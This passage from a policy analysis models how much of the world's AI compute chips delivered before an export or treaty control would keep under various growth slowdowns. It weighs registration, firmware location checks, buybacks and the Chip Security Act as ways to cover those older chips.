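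If the power available for AI doubles in 2027, grows 1.8-fold in 2028 and then stops growing, pre-control chips use 1/(2.0 × 1.8), or 28%, of the power at the end of 2028. If owners then replace a quarter of the watts each year, starting with the oldest chips, that share falls to about 3% by the end of 2029 and to zero early in 2030. Replacement at this rate requires new chips each year that use a little over half as much power as the chips delivered in 2028.

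If owners replace a quarter of their chips regardless of age, pre-control chips still use 12% of the power at the end of 2031. If they replace none, the share stays at 28%. The share therefore depends more on owners' decisions under a power limit than under a chip shortage.

Replacing a chip removes it from one site but not necessarily from the world's stock. If power is short in Virginia but available in another state, the owner can sell the old chips to someone in that state. The chips leave the stock only if nobody with spare power wants them.

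### Why operators short of power still keep old chips

Operators in 2026 kept their old chips even though they were short of power. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article about CoreWeave's A100 contract even gives power constraints as a reason old GPUs stay profitable. This seems to contradict the replacement condition, but there are at least three explanations.

The first is that new chips were scarce as well. A company with a limited number of new chips can put them in an old hall in place of the old chips, or in a new hall while the old chips keep running. On Patel's figures, each kilowatt of capacity in a new hall costs about $2,600 a year for the building and power equipment, spread over fifteen years, plus $900 a year for electricity. A kilowatt of A100s in an old hall brings in at least $8,000 a year. So a company that can get a new hall earns more by putting the new chips there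 than by replacing the old ones.

The condition therefore applies only where an owner has new chips and nowhere else to run them. In 2026 new data halls often opened late, but enough opened to take most of the chips that factories could make. If the power supply stopped growing while chip output kept rising, more owners would have new chips waiting and would start removing old ones to make room.

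Cape Fear Advisors makes a related argument that racks stay in place because a hall with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips in it, and earning any margin over running costs is better than leaving a rack switched off. This explains why owners don't switch old chips off, but they may still replace them. The scarcer the hall, the more its owner gains from filling it with better chips.

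Contracts and older buildings can also delay replacing old chips. CoreWeave cannot simply scrap A100s that it has promised to a customer until 2029. An old data hall may lack the cooling and heavy wiring that a rack of 72 Blackwells needs, and it earns nothing during a refit. Closing it for three months would lose about $2,000 in rent for each kilowatt of A100s, or a quarter of the yearly cost of the new chips.

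The K80s, P100s and V100s that Zeoli lists as already withdrawn were far less efficient than current chips, so their ages at withdrawal are weak evidence of how soon owners would remove a Blackwell.

### The same slowdown in gigawatts and H100e

"Flat shipments" could mean that chipmakers deliver the same compute every year, the same gigawatts, or the same value of chips. These differ because newer chips deliver more compute per watt and per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

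The next table starts with 53 million H100e and 60 GW at the end of 2026 and adds 64 million H100e, or 41 GW, in 2027. It assumes that owners retire no chips and that efficiency improves by 40% a year.

| What stays flat after 2027 | Pre-control share of compute, end of 2031 | Pre-control share of power, end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shipped (the scenario above) | 14% | 34% |
| Gigawatts shipped | 7% | 23% |
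| Spending on chips | 6% | 20% |

The first row is a much deeper slump than it sounds. If compute shipped stays flat while chips deliver 40% more compute per watt each year, the gigawatts shipped fall by 29% a year, to about 11 GW in 2031, which is less than the industry added in 2025. A limit on factory capacity or budgets would be closer to the second or third row, where pre-control chips keep about 6% or 7% of compute.

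The forecasts in gigawatts shift in the same way. If Europe 2031's 373 GW is for the end of 2031, pre-control chips would use 16% of the power but supply 4% to 5% of the compute. On the path based on EUV machines, which reaches 424 GW, they would use about 14% of the power and supply 3% to 4% of the compute. In the first table's gradual slowdown, they keep 10% of the compute measured in H100e, so that slowdown is more severe than either forecast.

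Slower progress in chip design would raise pre-control chips' share of compute but not their share of power. If that progress were 21% a year instead of 40%, their share of compute with flat gigawatts would be 10% instead of 7%.

### How much less old chips can do

Even H100e gives old chips too much credit for some kinds of work. Li's growth rates for 8-bit compute and agent capacity give a rough discount:

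1. Over one year, 8-bit compute grew from 1 to 2.6 and the capacity for running agents grew from 1 to 4.6.
2. If the old chips gained no capacity, the new ones supplied 1.6 of the compute and 3.6 of the capacity, or 2.25 units of capacity for each unit of compute.
3. An old H100e therefore did 1/2.25, or 44%, as much agent work as a new one.

Counting pre-control chips at 44% of their H100e lowers their share from 14% to 7% with flat shipments, from 22% to 11% with halved shipments, and from 10% to 5% in the gradual slowdown.

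This discount could be too small for the most demanding work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's benchmark results for coding agents. Racks of GB300s, which are built from Blackwell chips, ran 61,400 agents at once per megawatt, while H200s ran 2,600. That gap is far larger than the one in H100e per watt, where the B300 is only about 1.3 times as good as the H100.

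The gain from the next generation may be as large. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that on agent work, racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as racks of GB300s. If every pre-control chip performed like a GB300 and every later chip like a Rubin, the 23% of power that old chips use when gigawatts stay flat would do only about 1% of agent work.

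That is a lower bound, because Nvidia measured its own product and chose the best case, and many pre-control chips will themselves be Rubins delivered late in 2026 or TPUs. Old chips also do much better on work that can wait. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep older GPUs useful, partly because these models cost about a fifth as much per task to run as comparable closed ones. The discount for older chips therefore depends on the kind of work, so a share of usable compute needs to be given for a specific task.

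### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the scenario with flat shipments, where the pre-control share is 14%.

| Change | Pre-control share, end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| Shipments stay at their 2026 level from 2027 on | 24% |
| The stock also grows 2.2-fold in 2028, then shipments stay flat | 8% |
| The stock also grows 2.2-fold in 2028 and 2029, then shipments stay flat | 4% |
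| Owners retire 20% of chips of every age each year | 8% |
| Chips last five years on average | 5% |
| Chips last seven years on average | 11% |
| Old chips count for 44% of their H100e | 7% |
| Spending stays flat instead of compute shipped | 6% |
| Only running chips count, with a delay of one quarter | 15% |

The final share depends most on when shipments stop growing. Each extra year of rapid growth cuts it by over 40%, and if the stock keeps tripling throughout, the share is 0.4%. A slowdown soon after a control begins is much worse for the control than an equally sharp one two years later, because most of the dilution of pre-control chips happens in the first years.

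The two rows in the table assume that chip lifetimes are spread evenly over two years on either side of the average. If every chip instead lasted exactly five years, no pre-control chips would be left at the end of 2031, whereas with a lifetime of exactly six years they would keep a 9% share. One year of useful life matters far more in 2031 than in 2028 because 62% of the stock at the start of the control arrived during 2026, and those chips all reach the end of their lives at about the same time.

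The delay between delivery and use, which makes a large difference during a boom, hardly matters once shipments are flat.

Several of these changes could happen together. If shipments stay flat, 10% of chips are retired each year and the 44% discount applies, pre-control chips keep about 5% of the capacity for agents. If shipments instead fell to half their 2026 level in 2027 and stayed there, pre-control chips would supply 39% of compute at the end of 2031, or 32% if 10% of chips were retired each year. The cloud companies' existing orders make such an early drop unlikely.

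## What would a larger share of old chips change for chip controls?

If growth in the stock of AI chips is about to slow, governments have more reason to start controls early and to find ways to apply them to existing chips.

### The cost of starting late

The table compares a gradual slowdown with a steady market. In the gradual slowdown used earlier, the stock's yearly growth falls from 2.0-fold in 2027 to 1.25-fold in 2031, and here it stays at 1.25-fold afterwards. In the steady market, the stock grows 2.2-fold every year. The table shows shares of compute, measured in H100e, and assumes that owners retire no chips except in the third column.

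| Control covers chips delivered after | Uncovered at end of 2031, slowdown | The same, if owners retire 10% a year | Uncovered at end of 2031, steady growth | Uncovered share reaches 10%, slowdown | Uncovered share reaches 10%, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 10% | 7% | 1.9% | End of 2031 | End of 2029 |
| End of 2027 | 20% | 15% | 4.3% | Start of 2035 | End of 2030 |
| End of 2028 | 36% | 29% | 9.4% | Late 2037 | End of 2031 |
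| End of 2029 | 57% | 50% | 21% | Late 2039 | End of 2032 |

Delaying controls by a year multiplies the pre-control compute by the stock's growth in that year. A delay from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 therefore roughly doubles it in both markets. One more year of steady growth offsets that doubling, but once growth slows to 1.25-fold a year, offsetting it takes 3.1 years. The first year of delay therefore postpones the date when pre-control chips fall to 10% of the stock by about three years in the slowdown, compared with one year in the steady market.

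Part of the delay is engineering time. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, while chipmakers keep shipping chips without those changes. They therefore call methods that also work on existing chips "especially valuable".

Suppose a simple software check could start at the end of 2027 and a stronger hardware mechanism at the end of 2030. In the slowdown, the software check would cover 80% of compute at the end of 2031 and the hardware mechanism only 20%. With steady growth, they would cover 96% and 55%. A coming slowdown is therefore a reason to accept a weaker mechanism that is ready soon and add a better one later.

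### Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines

Export controls on chips affect AI models sooner than controls on the machines that make chips. A developer needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them, so a ban on chip sales starts to matter within about one to two and a half years. A ban on machines limits factories first, so one imposed in 2025 might reduce chip output late in the decade and affect AI models around 2030. For example, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and by 2023 this was clearly holding back its chips.

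If the decisive advances in AI come before 2028, new controls on chipmaking machines will be too late to affect them. Controls on chips might still be in time, but they don't take away the chips a country already has. A country with 5% of the world's compute and no new supply would have 0.5% after three years if the world's stock grew 2.2-fold a year, and 2.6% if it grew 1.25-fold a year. China would keep a larger share because it also makes chips, smuggles them in and rents chips located in other countries.

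When AI compute grows slowly, a country cut off from new chips falls behind mainly as its old chips wear out or become unprofitable to run. This happens only if the country can't make replacements, so slower growth makes controls on chipmaking machines more important relative to controls on chips.

### Do chip sales have only a short-term effect?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and monitors AI chips. Members could normally sell each other chips, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The reasoning is that chips typically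 last only a few years, so selling them has a fairly short-term effect, whereas a factory can make chips for many years.

"A few years" looks too short an estimate of how long chips stay in use, since large cloud providers seem to have kept typical chips for five to seven years. The longer lifespan makes little difference in a fast-growing market, because new chips soon outnumber old ones.

But the treaty could itself end that growth. It would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest expansion. If production only replaced the 10% of chips that owners retired each year, a country that stopped buying would still have 59% of its original share of world compute after five years. A country would therefore gain more from buying chips and then leaving the treaty than the short-life premise implies.

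To guard against this, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a country that leaves to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. A government determined to build forbidden AI might refuse, in which case the draft allows other members to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force.

The case for stricter rules on chipmaking equipment still holds when chips last longer, because an EUV machine helps make new chips every year it runs, while a shipment of chips adds to the stock only once.

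### Registering large sites

The simplest way to reach old chips is to make their owners report them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, every cluster larger than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An appendix suggests dealing with the largest clusters first:

| Cluster size | Registered by | Time to train a model at the treaty's limit | Useful ways for a government to find it |
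|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Day 1 | 3 hours | Reporting, sales records, satellites |
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Reporting, sales records, satellites |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days | Reporting, sales records, inspections |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days | Reporting, inspections, payments to owners |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years | Reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |

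The training limit is 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. The treaty's main text is stricter. It gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, which looks too short for the smallest ones if the appendix is right.

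Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters as small as about 10,000 H100e. A cluster that size would draw 12 to 18 MW if it used H100s or B200s. They expect that registering most of the world's AI chips would be quick, because a few facilities hold the vast majority. Those facilities could stay in place and privately owned, while owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would move their chips to monitored buildings and use them remotely.

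Registration would also be cheap compared with the chips. The roughly 53 million H100e expected by the end of 2026 could fill at most 5,300 sites of 10,000 H100e each. Five full-time inspectors at every site, at an assumed $200,000 each per year, would cost $5.3 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the 2026 capex of nine big cloud companies. Moving small clusters would add to this cost.

The number of small owners would grow as chips improve, since one server with eight B200s already counts as about 20 H100e. A register also shows only where the chips are. To learn how owners use them, inspectors would need continuing access, or the chips would need a way to report their use.

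### Updating chips that owners already have

Some mechanisms need only new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Location checks are the leading example. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method that works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,000 km away.
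4. Several servers repeat the test, and the areas they find overlap around the chip.

An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot send the reply faster than light. The owner could still cheat if the authority converts delays into distances using normal internet speeds, because a private, more direct line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Using many servers makes such cheating harder.

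The secret key is a more serious weakness. An owner who could copy it to a second chip could leave the second chip at the declared site and move the original. A retrofit is therefore only as secure as the key storage already in the chip, which an update can't improve.

Offline licensing would give an authority more control. The chip would track how much computation it had done and slow down or stop when its licence ran out. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this requires a reliable meter and protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Without that memory, an owner could forge or reuse licences, so licensing is harder to add to an old chip than a location check.

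Owners could also refuse the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with important security patches, but expect this to work mainly on individuals, not governments. They also doubt that today's chips could resist attacks by a state. Based on a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, they think a more secure mechanism would take two to five years to develop and that retrofitting old chips could take one to two years. The retrofitting estimate assumes governments are already tracking the chips, so the chips would have to be registered first.

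Nvidia's products suggest that basic location checks are feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country each chip is in. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement the tracking rules Congress was considering. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, had called the same rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

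The update itself might cost little. If it took every chip out of use for an hour, owners would lose about $150 million, assuming all 53 million H100e would otherwise have earned the H100's September 2026 rent of $2.75 per hour. Developing the mechanism, securing it and running the servers would cost more.

### Buying old chips back

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips from their owners, or let owners keep them in a monitored building, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply and destroy them so that nobody repairs them in secret.

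The price would depend heavily on why growth had slowed. At the rents of 2026, an H100 earns about $12,000 a year after running costs, so an owner who expected three more years of use would want roughly $36,000. In the bust described earlier, where rents fall by 80%, three years of income would come to about $2,500. The table applies these prices to every H100e in the stock at the end of 2026:

| Cause of the slowdown | Price per H100e | All 53 million H100e | 5% of the stock |
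|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of new chips | $36,000 | $1.9 trillion | $95 billion |
| Bust | $2,500 | $130 billion | $7 billion |

Buying the whole stock during a shortage would cost more than the big cloud companies plan to spend in 2027, and would take away compute when customers most wanted it. A bust is a much better time to buy, although a government that announced a large programme would push prices up. It makes little sense to buy chips in large data centres that inspectors can already monitor. Small clusters are a better target, since they are harder to find and their owners might come forward if paid. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even the owner of a small cluster would have something valuable to sell.

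A trade-in could cost less than a purchase if electricity limited growth, because many owners would want to replace their old chips anyway. The government would mainly have to influence where those chips went next, for example by slightly outbidding any buyer outside the control.

### Conditions on support and resale

A rule can take effect when a chip changes hands or needs maintenance. For example, a chipmaker could limit repairs and software updates to registered chips. This would work for only part of a chip's life, because an owner who no longer receives updates loses nothing by staying unregistered. If Nvidia supports the first Blackwell chips for eight years, as it did the V100, that support will last until about 2032. Most pre-control chips in use by then would still depend on it.

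A condition on resale would apply to a chip when it changed owners. This would be well suited to a bust, when bankruptcies put many used chips on the market. The condition would not affect owners who keep their chips, and it would reach honest sellers most easily. It would also give sellers who already intend to smuggle another reason to avoid official channels.

### What the US location bills would cover

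The leading US proposal, the Chip Security Act, already contains a condition on resale. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China, and a committee voted 42–0 for it, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Bill Huizenga then proposed a version for the annual defence bill in June 2026, and the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December.

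Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips within a year of the law's enactment. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it to another country, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country. Its effect on old chips would depend on where they are:

- **Chips in the United States** would be exempt, whether old or new. An owner who sold one abroad would be exporting it, so the requirement would then apply.
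- **Chips already abroad** would need a mechanism if they moved to another country or changed users. If they stayed with the same user, nothing in the amendment would require one.

Commerce could also verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of them. The amendment does not specify whether that includes chips exported before the law. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

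Congress could bring in more old chips by changing when the duty applies, without waiting for new hardware. Huizenga's amendment would not let Commerce use the new law to require a remote off switch or physical changes to a chip for location checks. The permitted methods include on-site audits, written confirmation from a trusted US operator, and location checks through software or firmware. Owners could use audits and written confirmations for any chip, and software checks for many. Rehman points out that the amendment calls for periodic audits, so an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

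The act would cover only a limited share of the world's compute. If it became law at the end of 2026 and its requirement began a year later, 20% of compute at the end of 2031 would predate the requirement in the gradual slowdown. If the United States kept receiving 72% of new AI compute, the act would apply to at most 28% of the remaining 80%, or about 22% of the world's compute, plus any older chips that changed hands abroad. This limit matters less for a law against smuggling, which is meant to track chips that leave the country.

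Longer deadlines have made the effect of a slowdown worse. The Senate bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location checks, and the later version doubled that. If growth were smooth during 2027, the shorter deadline would leave 14% of compute uncovered in 2031 instead of 20%. For stronger mechanisms, Commerce would have two years to complete a study and two more to decide whether to require them. If a requirement began at the end of 2030, 80% of the compute in use a year later would already have been delivered.

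Lawmakers have also weakened the reporting rules. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 required companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require this.

Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. Because the requirement would apply to operating a chip, it could cover old and new chips from the first day if Congress chose to include those already in use. A chip's delivery date would then matter much less.

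### How much does an uncovered share matter?

Most old chips are in large, known data centres whose owners obey the law. If a government could register 90% of pre-control chips, the uncovered share in 2031 would fall from 10% to 1% for a control that began at the end of 2026, and from 57% to 6% for one that began at the end of 2029. Good registration could thus make up for three years of delay, which is a strong reason not to treat all pre-control chips as lost. Registration would work less well for chips that a foreign government hides or that smugglers have already moved, and it can't add a mechanism that the maker didn't build into the chip.

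Slower growth also leaves fewer chips to register. By the end of 2029 the stock would be about 305 million H100e in the slowdown, compared with 564 million under steady growth. A late start would therefore leave fewer chips uncovered in the slowdown, even though they would make up a larger share of the stock in 2031. Scher and colleagues argue that the number matters rather than the share, because a developer who wants to train dangerous AI needs enough unmonitored chips. They also argue that new chips will not make the old ones irrelevant, even if growth stays fast.

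A slowdown would probably hold back the most advanced AI as well. If no chips retire, pre-control chips make up 10% of the stock once the total has grown tenfold since controls began, whether that takes three years or five. If the danger depends only on how much compute the world has, a slowdown delays the danger, and old chips make up the same share of the stock when it arrives. In that case, governments would lose nothing and have more time to prepare.

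Uncovered chips could be used to train advanced AI only if enough of them were in one place or in a few well-connected ones. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses 2.5% of the world's stock, so an uncovered 10% would be enough for four such runs at once, and 1.9% would not be enough for one. Developers already prefer newer chips for this work, and thousands of old chips spread among small owners pose little risk of being used for it. If frontier runs take up a larger share of the stock by 2031, pre-control chips will support fewer of them.

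Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. At that rate, even if owners retired 10% of pre-control chips a year, the chips left after five years could train about 140 times as many models of that ability as the whole group could at the start. Progress can also be sudden. In the research behind that estimate, the transformer, the design used in today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

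At that rate, the treaty's threshold of 16 H100e would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to block the same models. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as chips. Slower growth in compute might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

How much a slowdown matters therefore depends on the control's purpose. If a government wants to keep its rivals' compute small compared with its own, fast growth helps, and a slowdown makes old chips a bigger problem. If it wants to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of ability, it would have to control the old chips even if the total stock of chips kept tripling, because newer chips do not make the old ones any safer.
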